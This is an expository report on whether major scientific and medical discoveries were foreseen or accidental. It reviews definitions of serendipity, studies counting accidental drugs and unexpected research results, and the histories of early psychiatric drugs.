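# How often major scientific and medical advances were foreseen and how often they were surprises

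## What it means for a discovery to be foreseen or surprising

According to a timeline from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the physicists George Gamow, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted in 1948 that if the universe began in a Big Bang, it should still contain faint microwave radiation at about 5 degrees above absolute zero. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who did not know of the prediction, discovered this cosmic microwave background by accident when they detected noise they could not explain.

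Some major scientific and medical advances were stated goals, reached by a route that specialists could have described years earlier. Others came from a spilled chemical, a side effect or a study of something else. The balance between the two became a political issue in the twentieth century. According to a review in American Scientist (2004) of a history of the word "serendipity", many Marxists and some corporate managers and Pentagon officials believed that they could plan research with confidence, and their opponents cited accidental discoveries as evidence against them. The opponents included Irving Langmuir and Willis Whitney, pioneers of industrial research at General Electric, who both emphasized the role of accident when they argued against rigid planning.

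### Four questions

A dispute between "planned" and "accidental" leaves no good place for a result that theorists had predicted and its finders had not sought. Four separate questions do better:

1. Foreseen goal: did someone name the result as an aim before anyone reached it?
2. Foreseen route: could informed experts have named beforehand the kind of solution that worked?
3. Recognisable in advance: would experts who saw the solution before anyone tested it have expected it to work?
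4. Foreseen use: did the people doing the work intend what became its main use?

This scoring was created for this report and is not an established scale. A discovery can get a yes on some questions and a no on others, and many answers are a matter of judgement.

The second and third questions are the easiest to confuse. A crossword solver may fail for an hour to think of a word and still see that it is right when someone reads it out. Similarly, some scientific solutions would not have seemed strange to anyone, even though nobody had proposed them. An "unanticipated solution" solves a stated problem by a route experts did not foresee. In the strong form, experts would not even have recognised it as a solution if they had been shown it in advance.

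The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has put nearly the same distinction into symbols. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, gave every candidate solution three values between 0 and 1. The first, *p*, is the probability that the scientist comes up with it at the start. The second, *u*, is how useful it finally proves, and the third, *v*, is how much the scientist knew of that usefulness beforehand. Creativity is then

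*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*).

A fairly unlikely and fairly useful hunch, with *p* = 0.2, *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.5, scores 0.32. Because the terms are multiplied, an idea scores zero if it is useless, obvious or already known to work. A low *p* corresponds roughly to an unforeseen route, and a low *v* to a solution that was not recognisable in advance. However, Simonton's values describe the mind of one scientist, while the four questions concern what informed experts in general could have said, and a result can surprise the person who finds it without surprising anyone else.

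### Walpole, Merton and Roberts

The English writer Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in a letter to Horace Mann dated 28 January 1754, after tracing a badge on a Venetian family's coat of arms. Word Histories' *How Horace Walpole coined ‘serendipity’* (2017) reprints the text. He took the word from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who made discoveries "by accidents and sagacity". One prince worked out that a mule blind in the right eye had passed along the road, because something had eaten the grass only on the left, where it was worse. Walpole's definition required both an accident, such as coming across the cropped grass, and the sagacity to infer something from it. It also excluded anything the discoverer was trying to find, since "no discovery of a thing you are looking for comes under this description".

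The restriction did not last, and by 1877 a Dundee newspaper was using "serendipity" for the knack of coming upon exactly the book or servant one wanted, a use that Word Histories calls a misinterpretation. Scientists were late to adopt the word. The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016) dates the first recorded use of "serendipitous" to 1943, and in 1945 the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon devoted a book chapter to serendipity in research.

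Robert K. Merton, the American sociologist of science, gave serendipity its best-known academic definition in 1948. He described the "serendipity pattern" as the experience of "observing an unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" that leads to a new theory or extends an old one. Foster and Ellis (2014) explain the three adjectives in *Serendipity and its study*. The datum is unanticipated because it turns up as a by-product while the researcher is testing another hypothesis. It is anomalous because it conflicts with accepted theory or other established facts, and strategic because it has implications for general theory. A drug that works for reasons nobody understands may save many lives without being strategic in Merton's sense, so the definition suits the history of ideas better than the history of treatments.

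In 1989 Royston Roberts, who had written a book of accidental discoveries, used the term pseudoserendipity for a category that Walpole's restriction excludes: reaching by accident a result that one was already seeking. The standard example is Charles Goodyear, who had looked for about ten years for a way to make rubber withstand changes in temperature. A mixture of rubber and sulphur then touched a hot stove, and the heat produced vulcanised rubber.

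Scholars disagree about whether pseudoserendipity is a useful category. The philosopher Samantha Copeland thinks it puts the surprise in the wrong place. In *On serendipity in science* (2019), she points out that Goodyear had no hypothesis about heat when he used the stove, so the outcome was only indirectly related to what he was trying to do at that moment, as in Walpole's kind of case. Simonton also gives the distinction little importance. In both kinds of case *p* and *v* are zero, and the only real difference is that the pseudoserendipitous inventor already knows what would count as success.

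Scholars apply the labels differently. The serendipity researcher Pek van Andel, whose classification Foster and Ellis reproduce, called penicillin a case of pseudoserendipity, while Simonton uses it as the model of true serendipity. They disagree about whether Alexander Fleming was looking for such a substance, which is a question about the goal, but neither doubts that the route was a surprise. Judging the goal and the route separately preserves this agreement.

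### Yaqub's types and mechanisms

*Serendipity* (Yaqub 2016; final version in *Research Policy*, 2018) offers the most careful sorting of serendipitous discoveries. Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, spent six months in Merton's archive and collected 118 discoveries that someone had called serendipitous. Yaqub excluded eight whose only remarkable feature was that several people had made them independently at the same time, then sorted the rest by whether the researchers had a defined problem in mind and by what kind of problem the finding solved.

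| Type | Search | What the finding solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Targeted | A different problem | Eduard Buchner, trying to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation, found in 1897 that yeast extract without living cells still ferments sugar |
| Mertonian | Targeted | The intended problem, by an unexpected route | Goodyear's rubber on the stove |
| Bushian | Untargeted | A problem that already existed | Constantin Fahlberg, studying the general properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands in 1879 and had found saccharin |
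| Stephanian | Untargeted | A later problem that nobody had yet posed | Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask in 1903, saw that a dried film held the pieces together, and later thought of car windscreens |

The Mertonian type includes the cases Roberts had treated separately. Yaqub found support for it in Merton's private notes, where Merton calls Walpole's rule "too restrictive" and says that serendipity comes in degrees. Two other types are named after Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan. Bush, who drew up the plan for American science policy in 1945, argued that useful discoveries often come from remote and unexpected sources. Stephan described research that answers questions no one has yet asked.

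A discovery's type can depend on how long a period one considers. Goodyear's discovery looks untargeted at the moment at the stove, but ten years of context make it targeted. Fahlberg's programme had a broad remit, but a sugar import company paid for it. Uses also change over time. Roy Plunkett was looking for a non-toxic refrigerant when he made Teflon, which at first seemed too expensive to be useful. The builders of the atomic bomb then used it for gaskets that had to resist a corrosive gas, and cooking pans followed decades later. The four questions raise the same problem, so the working rule is to judge the goal by the whole research programme and the use by whatever came to matter most.

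Yaqub acknowledges that an example had only to be plausible to enter the collection, and that Merton himself suspected many of the anecdotes were exaggerated or legendary. The grid can therefore show what kinds of surprise exist, but not how common each is. It also does not address the third question, because a Mertonian discovery may be one that all specialists would have accepted immediately or one that they would all have laughed at.

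Yaqub also asked how such discoveries come about, and described four mechanisms.

The first kind of surprise is theory-led. A researcher who holds a theory knows what to expect and so notices when something else happens. The discoverers of nuclear fission had asked whether irradiating uranium produces radium, so the actual result stood out.

In observer-led cases, the observer's habits, position or instruments matter more than theory. For example, a nurse noticed that jaundiced babies near a sunny window recovered faster than others. She worked in a hospital, where staff report what they see. Doctors followed up her report, and light is now a standard treatment for newborn jaundice.

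Error-borne discoveries begin with a mistake. Barry Marshall, who with Robin Warren showed that bacteria can cause stomach ulcers, failed for months to grow the organism. The laboratory threw away culture plates that showed no growth after 48 hours. Over one Easter weekend the plates stayed in the incubator for five days, and the bacteria grew.

The last mechanism, network-emergent, depends on other people. Peter Agre was trying to isolate a blood group antigen when a second protein kept appearing in the tests, apparently as a contaminant. A former haematology professor suggested it might be a channel in the cell membrane, and Agre proved that it was.

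Most cases involve more than one of these mechanisms. Yaqub thinks each is necessary to some degree and none is likely to be sufficient alone. The ulcer discovery depended on both the long weekend and Warren, a pathologist who kept seeing bacteria in stomach biopsies when specialists believed that none could live in the stomach.

### A label that comes afterwards

Copeland argues that an event can be called serendipitous only once it has led to a valuable outcome, because the outcome gives the earlier accident its significance. Her best evidence comes from two scientists in separate laboratories who, at almost the same time, saw the ears of their experimental rabbits go limp. Both were surprised and thought the effect worth pursuing. Dr Kellner went on to different work, but Dr Thomas eventually learned how the enzyme papain alters the structure of ear cartilage. Only Thomas's observation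 became a serendipitous discovery, although the two scientists had seen nearly the same thing.

Ross, Copeland and Firestein (2024), in *Serendipity in Scientific Research*, compare the bias in stories of accidental discovery to publication bias, since people tell these stories only when they end well. A collection of them leaves out the anomalies that led nowhere, so it cannot show how often a surprise leads to a discovery, or whether scientists who pursue anomalies do better than those who stick to their plans.

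Hindsight also encourages people to single out one decisive moment in a long process. The isolation of vitamin C depended in part on a student, Joseph Svirbely, who had worked on scurvy in an American laboratory and then happened to join Albert Szent-Györgyi's in Hungary, where there was an unidentified sample to test. Howard Gest, whose account Copeland cites, found several such accidents in the story and could not name any one of them as the crucial event. Most of the famous cases similarly have planned and unplanned stages, and whether the whole discovery seems foreseen or surprising depends on which stage the writer emphasizes.

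### Why a planned search can have an unexpected result

Suppose a company tests 10,000 chemicals against a microbe and finds one that kills it. The discovery was planned, in that the company had a goal, a budget and a protocol under which every chemical would be tested. But nobody could have predicted which chemical would work, which is why the company had to test so many.

Salvarsan, an early treatment for syphilis, is a historical example on a smaller scale. Paul Ehrlich had seen that certain dyes attach to bacteria, and reasoned that some chemical might kill a germ selectively. Yaqub counts Salvarsan as the 606th preparation, after experiments on 605 others, and adds that Ehrlich knew very little about how it worked. Ehrlich had named the goal, and the drug was used as intended. He had also foreseen the general route, a synthetic chemical that harms the microbe more than the patient. The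 answer to the third question is no, because an expert who saw the formula beforehand would have had little reason to prefer it to similar compounds.

The discovery of a drug can be both planned and unexpected, because "planned" describes how people searched and "unexpected" describes what they could predict about the result. American Scientist describes an old puzzle about discovery: a person who knows exactly what to look for will discover nothing new, but a person with no idea what to look for will not know when to stop. Ehrlich got around this puzzle because he had a way to test for the answer before he knew what it was.

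Simonton's formula leads to the same conclusion. The winning compound in a screen has a *v* near 0, because nobody knew it would work, but a *p* near 1, because the protocol was certain to reach it. Its creativity is therefore close to zero, however great the surprise. That seems right, because a screen removes the need for anyone to think of the answer, provided that the answer is on the list. If the answer is a kind of thing nobody thought to include, testing more candidates of the usual kind will not find it, and the unforeseen route becomes a real obstacle.

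For research policy, surprises therefore do not by themselves count against directed research, meaning research that people fund and organise to reach a stated practical goal. Yaqub also argues that if serendipity turns out to be as common in targeted work as in untargeted work, one of the usual arguments for basic science becomes weaker. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) argues that new tools commonly set off surprising discoveries, so planners can bring about more such discoveries by developing tools. This is a looser kind of prediction, because one may reasonably expect a new instrument to reveal something without being able to say what.

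Whether an advance can be foreseen matters for artificial intelligence. Machines that carry out known plans quickly could speed up every advance whose route experts can already describe, but for an advance that needs an unanticipated solution, they would have to find something nobody had thought to ask for. Van Andel held that a computer cannot generate pure serendipity. Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues (2014) reply in *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context* that designers can still raise a system's chances of it.

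## Attempts to count accidental and planned discoveries

Published estimates of how often surprise plays a part in discovery range from about 6%, for medicines on the market, to 75%, for research papers by scientists in Japan. Much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers counted. Some counted chance events, some answers to questions nobody had asked, and others research that ended up in a different field from the one it was funded in.

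### Accidents among marketed drugs

Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012), in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, tried to count how many of today's drugs were discovered partly by accident. They searched three books on the history of drugs and one scientific paper, and recorded every story that included both a chance event and a person who understood what it meant. They then used DrugBank, an online database, to narrow the list to approved small molecules still in clinical use. That left 84 drugs, or 5.8% of the 1,437 small-molecule drugs on the market.

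In 31 of the 84 cases, the accident happened in a laboratory. The other 53 drugs turned out to help with a condition their makers did not have in mind. Dimenhydrinate, for example, started as an antihistamine and became the travel sickness remedy Dramamine after a clinical trial participant noticed the effect by chance. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues call all 53 cases pseudoserendipity. The label fits badly, because the makers of the antihistamine were not looking for a travel sickness remedy.

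The next step was to add derivatives, meaning drugs that resemble one of the 84 in chemical structure and treat the same condition. The search found 116 derivatives of the laboratory discoveries and 147 of the clinical ones, which gives

84 + 263 = 347 drugs, and 347 / 1,437 = 24.1%.

Including derivatives quadruples the percentage without adding any accidental discoveries. Penicillin alone adds 21 derivatives, including ampicillin and amoxicillin. The tranquilliser chlordiazepoxide adds 20, including diazepam, and the antihistamine promethazine adds another 20. Eight of the original drugs account for 116 of the 263 derivatives, while 26 have none.

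With derivatives included, 24.1% is a reasonable estimate of the share of modern drugs that descend from an accidental discovery, but not of how often finding a drug takes an accident. Without the original penicillin, there would probably be no amoxicillin. But the chemists who made amoxicillin wanted a better antibiotic and got one by modifying a molecule that already killed bacteria, so both the goal and the route were foreseen.

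The 5.8% figure understates the answer to the second question, because the 1,437 drugs also include derivatives of drugs that researchers found by planned work. A fair comparison would group all the drugs into families and calculate the proportion of families that began with an accident. The 84 accidental families average about 4.1 members. If planned families were the same size on average, accidents would have started 24.1% of all families. If every planned drug were the only member of its family, the share would be 84 out of 1,174, or 7.2%. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues did not sort the planned drugs into families, so the true share cannot be determined from their data. It could lie between these figures, or above 24.1% if planned families are larger than accidental ones.

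The lists also contain inconsistencies. Dicoumarol, an anticoagulant, appears once as an accidental discovery and again, under the spelling "dicumarol", as a derivative of warfarin. The rule requires derivatives to have the same use as the original drug, but the derivatives of promethazine, an allergy drug, include chlorpromazine and fluphenazine, which doctors use mainly for psychosis.

The choice of sources is a more serious problem. One of the three books is called *Happy Accidents*, and the paper's title begins "Chance favors the prepared mind". Authors who collect stories of chance will find more of them than a historian who picked drugs at random, and may accept weaker ones. For 35 of the 84 drugs, only one of the four sources describes an accident.

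Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues think the bias runs the other way. They acknowledge that four sources give a limited view, but say that researchers may leave accidents out of their reports to present the work as standard scientific method. If so, the real share would be higher than 24%. This is plausible, since scientific papers rarely describe how an idea came about, but we can't tell from this how many accidents are missing.

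For cancer drugs the study gives a higher figure, 31 out of 88, or 35.2%. Thirteen of these are original discoveries and 18 are derivatives, so the originals alone make up 14.8%. The thirteen include aspirin and celecoxib, better known as painkillers, and imatinib and sorafenib, which came from searches for molecules to block chosen enzymes. For both imatinib and sorafenib, the study's evidence of an accident is a single book. Removing these two would lower the cancer figure only to 33%, but they show how broad the criterion is. A drug counts if chance "aided" its discovery in some way, so one lucky step can put a drug that chemists designed for a purpose in the same category as penicillin.

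Drugs that act on the brain and nervous system make up 17 of the 53 clinical discoveries, more than any other group. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues suggest that this is because chemists find it hard to design compounds that pass from the blood into the brain, and because laboratories have few tests that imitate mental illness or pain. A planned search needs a way to recognise success, and where no laboratory test exists, the first useful sign may be an unexpected change in a patient.

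### Famous discoveries and ordinary papers

Simonton states that about 25% of scientific discoveries relied on chance "in some significant way". The figure comes from a 2012 book chapter by the philosopher Paul Thagard, who analysed 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions to see whether each combined existing ideas. The 25% applies only to the discoveries. Ross and colleagues cite the same chapter when they write that the rate of serendipitous discovery is unclear but "has been estimated to be high", so both statements rest on the same 100 cases.

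A list of breakthroughs has an advantage over a list of happy accidents because its discoveries are chosen for their importance, not for how they came about. But 100 cases is a small sample, and whether chance was "significant" in each is a matter of judgement. If a historian classified ten of them differently, the result could fall to 15% or rise to 35%. The list also leaves out ordinary research, which makes up most of science.

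Another method is to ask scientists about their own work. Between 2009 and 2011, Hitotsubashi University, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy and the Georgia Institute of Technology surveyed scientists about papers they had published from 2001 to 2006. They received about 2,100 replies from Japan and 2,300 from the United States, with response rates of 27% and 26%. About a third of the papers were among the 1% most cited in their field, and the rest were chosen at random from other papers. The survey asked whether the research had "found the answers to questions not originally posed", a definition of serendipity taken from Paula Stephan.

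Nagaoka, Igami and colleagues (2011), in *Knowledge creation process in science*, reported these results:

| Answer | Japan, most cited | Japan, other papers | US, most cited | US, other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research answered a question not originally posed | 75% | 65% | 49% | 42% |
| Main result was more significant than expected | 69% | 51% | 72% | 59% |
| Research process was quite different from the plan | 6% | 4% | 7% | 6% |
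| Both the process and the main result were as expected | 11% | 17% | 14% | 17% |

The two countries in the first row differ mostly because the question was worded differently. American scientists could answer yes only if their paper's main result was serendipitous, while the Japanese figures also include serendipitous side results. When the researchers followed up in Japan and counted only main results, the share fell to 40%, close to the American level.

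Murayama, Nirei and Shimizu (2015), in *Management of science, serendipity, and research performance*, used the same survey to study how team management affects serendipity. In the working paper that preceded the article, they reported that about 55% of respondents in the two countries combined obtained their main finding through serendipity. This is probably too high, because the Japanese answers also covered side results. A figure between 40% and 50% fits the follow-up better.

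This is still far above Thagard's 25%, but the survey's criterion was much easier to meet. A chemist who sets out to measure how fast a reaction goes and also learns why it slows down has answered a question not originally posed, even if no accident occurred. Stephan distinguishes unexpected results from accidents, and Nagaoka and colleagues quote her example of Louis Pasteur, who discovered bacteria while working on problems of the French wine industry. She considers that result unexpected but "hardly" an accident.

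According to the table's other rows, only 11% to 17% of papers came from projects in which both the process and the main result matched expectations. The research turned out quite different from the plan in only 4% to 7% of cases. Most projects seem to have changed course somewhat without abandoning their original direction. In both countries, scientists whose work departed furthest from the plan were at least 30 percentage points more likely to report serendipity than those who had kept to it.

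It is less clear whether serendipitous work is better. The most-cited papers had higher rates of serendipity in both countries, but Murayama and colleagues found no significant relation between serendipity and citations in a simple regression. They suspected that this comparison was distorted because teams judge how valuable an unexpected finding is before deciding whether to pursue and publish it. In the regression, serendipity was associated with more citations only after they used a statistical method meant to correct for this.

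The survey covers only projects that led to a published paper, and about three-quarters of the scientists who received it did not reply. Those who did had to remember what they had expected several years earlier. Knowing how a project ended, they may have misremembered the plan as closer to the result than it was, or they may have exaggerated the surprise to tell a better story, and their answers do not show which.

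### Tracing advances back to earlier research

Other researchers started with a finished advance and traced the research that led to it. They asked whether basic or directed research had contributed more, which is related to the question of surprise but not the same. Basic researchers often get the result they were aiming for but do not foresee the practical use that someone else later makes of it.

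In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense's Project Hindsight traced the origins of the department's weapons. According to *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), the project's 1966 report concluded that university research had contributed very little, that research with a defined mission was the most effective, and that focused funding led to the shortest delay between discovery and use. Also in 1966, President Lyndon Johnson said that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time to "zero in on the targets".

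The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research in the United States, responded with its own study, Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science, or TRACES (1968). TRACES followed the histories of several innovations, including the oral contraceptive and the video tape recorder, and found that most of the key events it identified came from research with no practical mission, which is nearly the opposite of the Hindsight result.

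The time window explains much of the difference. Hindsight covered roughly the twenty years before the weapons were built, while TRACES went back about fifty. If a 1960 missile contains transistors, a study that goes back only to 1945 will include the transistor's invention in 1947, at a company laboratory looking for a replacement for the vacuum tube. It will miss the quantum theory of solids, which physicists developed in the 1920s and 1930s with no such device in mind. Directed research tends to come late in a technology's history, so a short window favours it.

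The choice of events matters as much as the time window. Engineers listing what made a missile possible will name improvements to its parts. They will not list quantum mechanics as an event in the history of every weapon that depends on it, though a historian writing about the same missile might put it first.

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, thought that lessons from weapons might not apply to medicine. Their 1976 study in *Science* covered the ten most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, chosen by a vote of 40 to 50 specialists. The ten included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. With the help of consultants, they identified 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances required, and then 529 "key articles" that had contributed to them.

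They found that 41% of the key articles were not clinically oriented, meaning that the authors mentioned no interest in a human disease, apart from speculation at the end. This is a fairly good measure of whether the scientists foresaw a medical use. The share for individual advances ranged from 16% for polio to 56% for new diagnostic methods.

People more often cite the study's finding that 62% of the key research was basic. But Comroe and Dripps counted research as basic whenever the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even if the purpose was to treat patients. Of 567 entries in their classification, 209 were basic research without a clinical aim and 141 were basic research with one. Only the first group, 37% of the total, matches the usual picture of scientists following their curiosity.

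Richard Smith, then an assistant editor of the *British Medical Journal*, criticised the study in 1987 as unscientific. Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose the physicians they consulted, or how they narrowed about 4,000 articles to 529. They also sent some of their lists to outside reviewers, who picked an average of 8.4 key articles per list, compared with 6.7 for Comroe and Dripps. Comroe and Dripps did not report how often the reviewers chose the same articles.

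Mason, Green and Grant (2001), in *Factors that lead to advances in neonatal intensive care*, tried to repeat the method as closely as they could for newborn care. They surveyed specialists to get a list of advances, which was headed by mechanical ventilation, replacement surfactant and antenatal steroids. Surfactant keeps the air sacs of the lungs open, and doctors give steroids before a premature birth to help the baby's lungs mature.

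The attempt failed because it was hard to define what counts as essential knowledge. Grant and colleagues give the steroids as an example. Doctors had known about the treatment for some time, but hospitals adopted it widely only after a meta-analysis combined the results of earlier trials. The mathematics of combining trials was therefore essential to the advance, and so was much of statistics. A stricter definition gave every treatment almost the same history of a basic discovery followed by animal trials, human trials and use. Grant and colleagues concluded that nobody could repeat the original study from its published description.

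They replaced expert judgement with citations. For each of five advances, they collected papers from 1995 to 1999, listed every article those papers cited, and kept the most-cited 5%. They repeated this with the references of the articles they had kept until they had four generations of papers. They then classified each paper as basic or clinical according to the journal it appeared in. When they had traced the citations back about 17 years, between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, compared with 62% in Comroe and Dripps.

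The two results don't really conflict, because the studies defined "basic" differently. Under the newer method, a paper on the mechanism of a lung disease would not count as basic if it appeared in a clinical journal. Grant and colleagues also had to leave more than a third of the papers unclassified. They began with clinical papers, which mostly cite other clinical papers, and kept only the most cited papers at each step. This probably removed many older laboratory studies.

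Grant and colleagues' data show that the measured share of basic research depends on how far back a study looks. Among the papers on replacement surfactant, the share in basic journals rose from 8% in the newest generation to 21% in the oldest. For mechanical ventilation, it rose from 10% to 18%. The oldest generation dates mostly from the late 1970s and early 1980s, and if the trend continued, a fifth or sixth generation would have raised the figures again. Grant and colleagues warn against reading too much into the percentages.

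### Comparing grants with their results

Tracing backwards also leaves out research that led nowhere. Starting from the grants partly avoids this. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, has long resisted demands from Congress and patient groups to tie its funding more closely to specific diseases. Its directors have replied that research on one disease often helps with another. In a 2014 paper, the economist Bhaven Sampat pointed out that this was a hypothesis and tested it.

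Sampat compared each NIH institute's main disease area with the subjects of the papers its grants produced, the patents that cited those papers, and the drugs those patents protected. Mark McKenna summarises the results in a 2015 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Between 50% and 60% of the publications fell outside the institute's main disease area, and nearly half of the drugs were linked to a grant from a different area. Sampat also looked at a smaller set of drugs based on patents held by NIH-funded researchers. Among those he could trace to a grant for a specific disease, 23% were first approved for a different disease.

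McKenna thinks the way research is funded may explain some of the crossing between diseases, but probably not all of it. Some institutes fund basic research or cover several diseases. Scientists also apply where there is money, so a researcher interested in cell division might write a proposal about cancer and then do the work he or she had always planned.

*Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub, Sampat and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale and with finer categories. Since 2008 the NIH has labelled its grants by disease, condition and research area, and there are now 293 of these categories. The study matched 90,962 grants from 2008 to 2016 with the papers that resulted, which gave about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs. A category was "unexpected" if the paper had it and the grant did not. For example, if a grant is labelled diabetes, obesity and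 nutrition, and a resulting paper is labelled diabetes, obesity and heart disease, one of the paper's three categories is unexpected.

The NIH does not label papers, so Aslan and colleagues trained a computer program to do it. The program learned from grant abstracts which words tend to go with which categories, giving more weight to words that are frequent in one abstract but rare in others. They compared 11 algorithms on the 10% of grants held out of the training, and chose the one whose labels best matched the NIH's own. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found, was 74%.

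With this program they obtained the following results:

- 70% of papers had at least one category that the grant did not have.
- On average, 40% of a paper's categories were unexpected.
- In 13% of cases, none of the paper's categories matched the grant.

Some categories are nearly identical, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so a change of category may mean very little. When Aslan and colleagues merged similar categories into 32 groups, the three figures fell to 58%, 33% and 11%.

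Mistakes by the program could also create false surprises. To estimate how many, the team randomly deleted unexpected categories, with higher odds of deletion for those the program tended to assign wrongly, and repeated this 100 times. The 70% figure fell to 66%, and the 58% figure for merged categories fell to 55%. The team did not correct for categories the program had missed, which would have raised the figures.

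The error rates came from grant abstracts, however, and a program that labels grants well might do worse with papers. Aslan and colleagues therefore carried out a small check by hand. Two experts classified 40 grants and one paper from each, using the International Classification of Diseases and without knowing which paper belonged to which grant. After discarding two pairs, the researchers compared the experts' labels with the program's:

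| Program's result | Pairs | Experts also found a different disease |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected disease category | 19 | 18 |
| No unexpected disease category | 19 | 4 |

The experts and the program agreed on 33 of the 38 pairs. That is reassuring, but the sample is tiny, and the experts judged only whether the disease had changed. Nobody asked the scientists whether they had been surprised, and Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that what looks unexpected in the text may not have surprised the investigators or others in the field.

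A new category also doesn't show that a paper was a breakthrough, or even that its topic was unplanned. A short grant abstract may leave out a disease that the applicant intended to study. A routine paper on heart disease from a diabetes grant counts the same as a discovery that changes the treatment of both diseases. When Aslan and colleagues looked only at the most-cited 10%, 5% and 1% of papers, their results changed by at most 1.4%. Unexpected categories should be more common among these papers if they indicate important work.

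In the dispute over planning, opponents of targeting can cite the 70% figure. Supporters can reply that 87% of papers shared at least one category with the grant, so most of the money produced at least some work on its intended subject.

The NIH awards some grants in response to a request for applications, in which it sets money aside for a narrowly defined topic. Surprisingly, papers from these grants were about 4 percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category than those from other grants, after controlling for grant size and other factors. Also controlling for the broad type of grant reduced the difference to about 3 points. Research on specific diseases stayed slightly closer to its subject, with a share of unexpected categories about 3 points lower.

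These differences are small, and the study cannot show what caused them. Perhaps the NIH issues its requests in new fields, where researchers move around more. Still, by this measure, calls for research on a chosen topic do not seem to suppress unexpected results. This is relevant to Yaqub's argument that if serendipity is as common in targeted research as in basic research, one of the usual arguments for basic science no longer holds.

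### What each study counts as a surprise

The percentages cannot be averaged because they measure different things. The drug count combines unforeseen routes and unforeseen uses. The survey is mainly about the goal, and the tracing and grant studies are mainly about the use. None tests whether a solution was recognisable in advance, which would require a detailed history of each case.

| Study | What the researchers counted | What they treated as a surprise, or as undirected research | Result |
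|---|---|---|---|
| Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues | 1,437 marketed drugs | A chance event that helped the discovery | 5.8%, or 24.1% with derivatives |
| Thagard, as cited by Simonton | 100 breakthrough discoveries | A significant role for chance | About 25% |
| Nagaoka and colleagues | Published papers | An answer to a question not originally posed | 42–49% in the US, 65–75% in Japan |
| Comroe and Dripps | 529 key articles in heart and lung medicine | No mention of a clinical interest | 41% |
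| Grant and colleagues | Papers behind five advances in newborn care | Publication in a basic research journal | 2–21% |
| Sampat, as reviewed in Jotwell | Drugs linked to NIH grants | A grant from a different disease area | Nearly 50% |
| Aslan and colleagues | 1.25 million grant–paper pairs | A category that the grant did not have | 70%, or 58% after merging |

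## Psychiatric drugs: accidents in the 1950s, design afterwards

Before about 1950, doctors had few drugs except sedatives for serious mental illness. They also put patients with schizophrenia into insulin comas, induced seizures, or cut connections in the frontal lobes. Between 1949 and 1960, psychiatrists gained drugs for mania, psychosis, depression and anxiety, and they still use the main families of these drugs.

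### What the researchers were looking for

John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist whose laboratory was an unused hospital kitchen, thought that mania was a kind of poisoning. As with an overactive thyroid, the body might be producing too much of a normal substance, which would then appear in the urine. *The Rise of a Legend* (Fountoulakis, 2025) describes how Cade injected patients' urine into guinea pigs to test this. Urine from a manic patient could kill the animals at a dose of 0.25 ml per 30 g of body weight, compared with at least 0.75 ml for urine from anyone else.

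Urea alone could kill guinea pigs, and Cade wanted to know whether uric acid made it more toxic. Uric acid barely dissolves in water, so he used lithium urate, a soluble salt of it. To his surprise, the lithium protected them from the urea. When he gave them lithium carbonate on its own, they became lethargic, and he concluded that it might calm manic patients.

Much of this reasoning was wrong. Fountoulakis considers the result about manic urine mistaken and thinks the guinea pigs were showing early signs of lithium poisoning, since later researchers could reproduce the lethargy only with toxic doses. But Cade's next step was deliberate. He took lithium himself, gave it to ten patients with mania, and reported in 1949 that all ten had improved. His first patient died of lithium poisoning the following year, and Cade abandoned the work. The Danish physician Mogens Schou then ran a controlled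 trial that alternated lithium with placebo. According to *A History of the Pharmacological Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* (2018), 12 of 30 patients with typical mania clearly responded. Another 15 improved but may have done so without the drug.

Chlorpromazine came out of a failed search for a malaria drug. Chemists at the French company Rhône-Poulenc had made a group of compounds called phenothiazines, some of which worked as antihistamines. Henri Laborit, a navy surgeon, added one of these to a drug mixture he used against surgical shock and looked for something stronger. He noticed that chlorpromazine left patients relaxed and detached but conscious (Lyman and McCutcheon, 2025, *Antipsychotic drugs at 75*). In February 1952, Laborit and his colleagues suggested using it in psychiatry. Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker tested it at a Paris psychiatric hospital, and that year they described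 its effects in 38 patients with "excited states", according to *Magic Bullets for Mental Disorders*. Laborit had been looking for a calming drug, but the kind of calm it produced and how much it helped people with psychosis were surprises.

Iproniazid was a tuberculosis drug. *Role of serendipity in the discovery of classical antidepressant drugs* (López-Muñoz, D’Ocón and colleagues, 2022) traces its use in depression to a New York hospital where, in 1952, patients taking it became livelier and more sociable. Their doctors regarded this as a side effect. Other researchers found that iproniazid stopped the drug reserpine from immobilising mice. The psychiatrist Nathan Kline knew of these experiments, and his team deliberately tried iproniazid on 17 severely withdrawn patients with schizophrenia and 7 with depression. They reported great improvement in 70% of those treated. Within a year of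 the first presentations in April 1957, more than 400,000 people with depression had taken iproniazid, although US regulators had authorised it only for tuberculosis.

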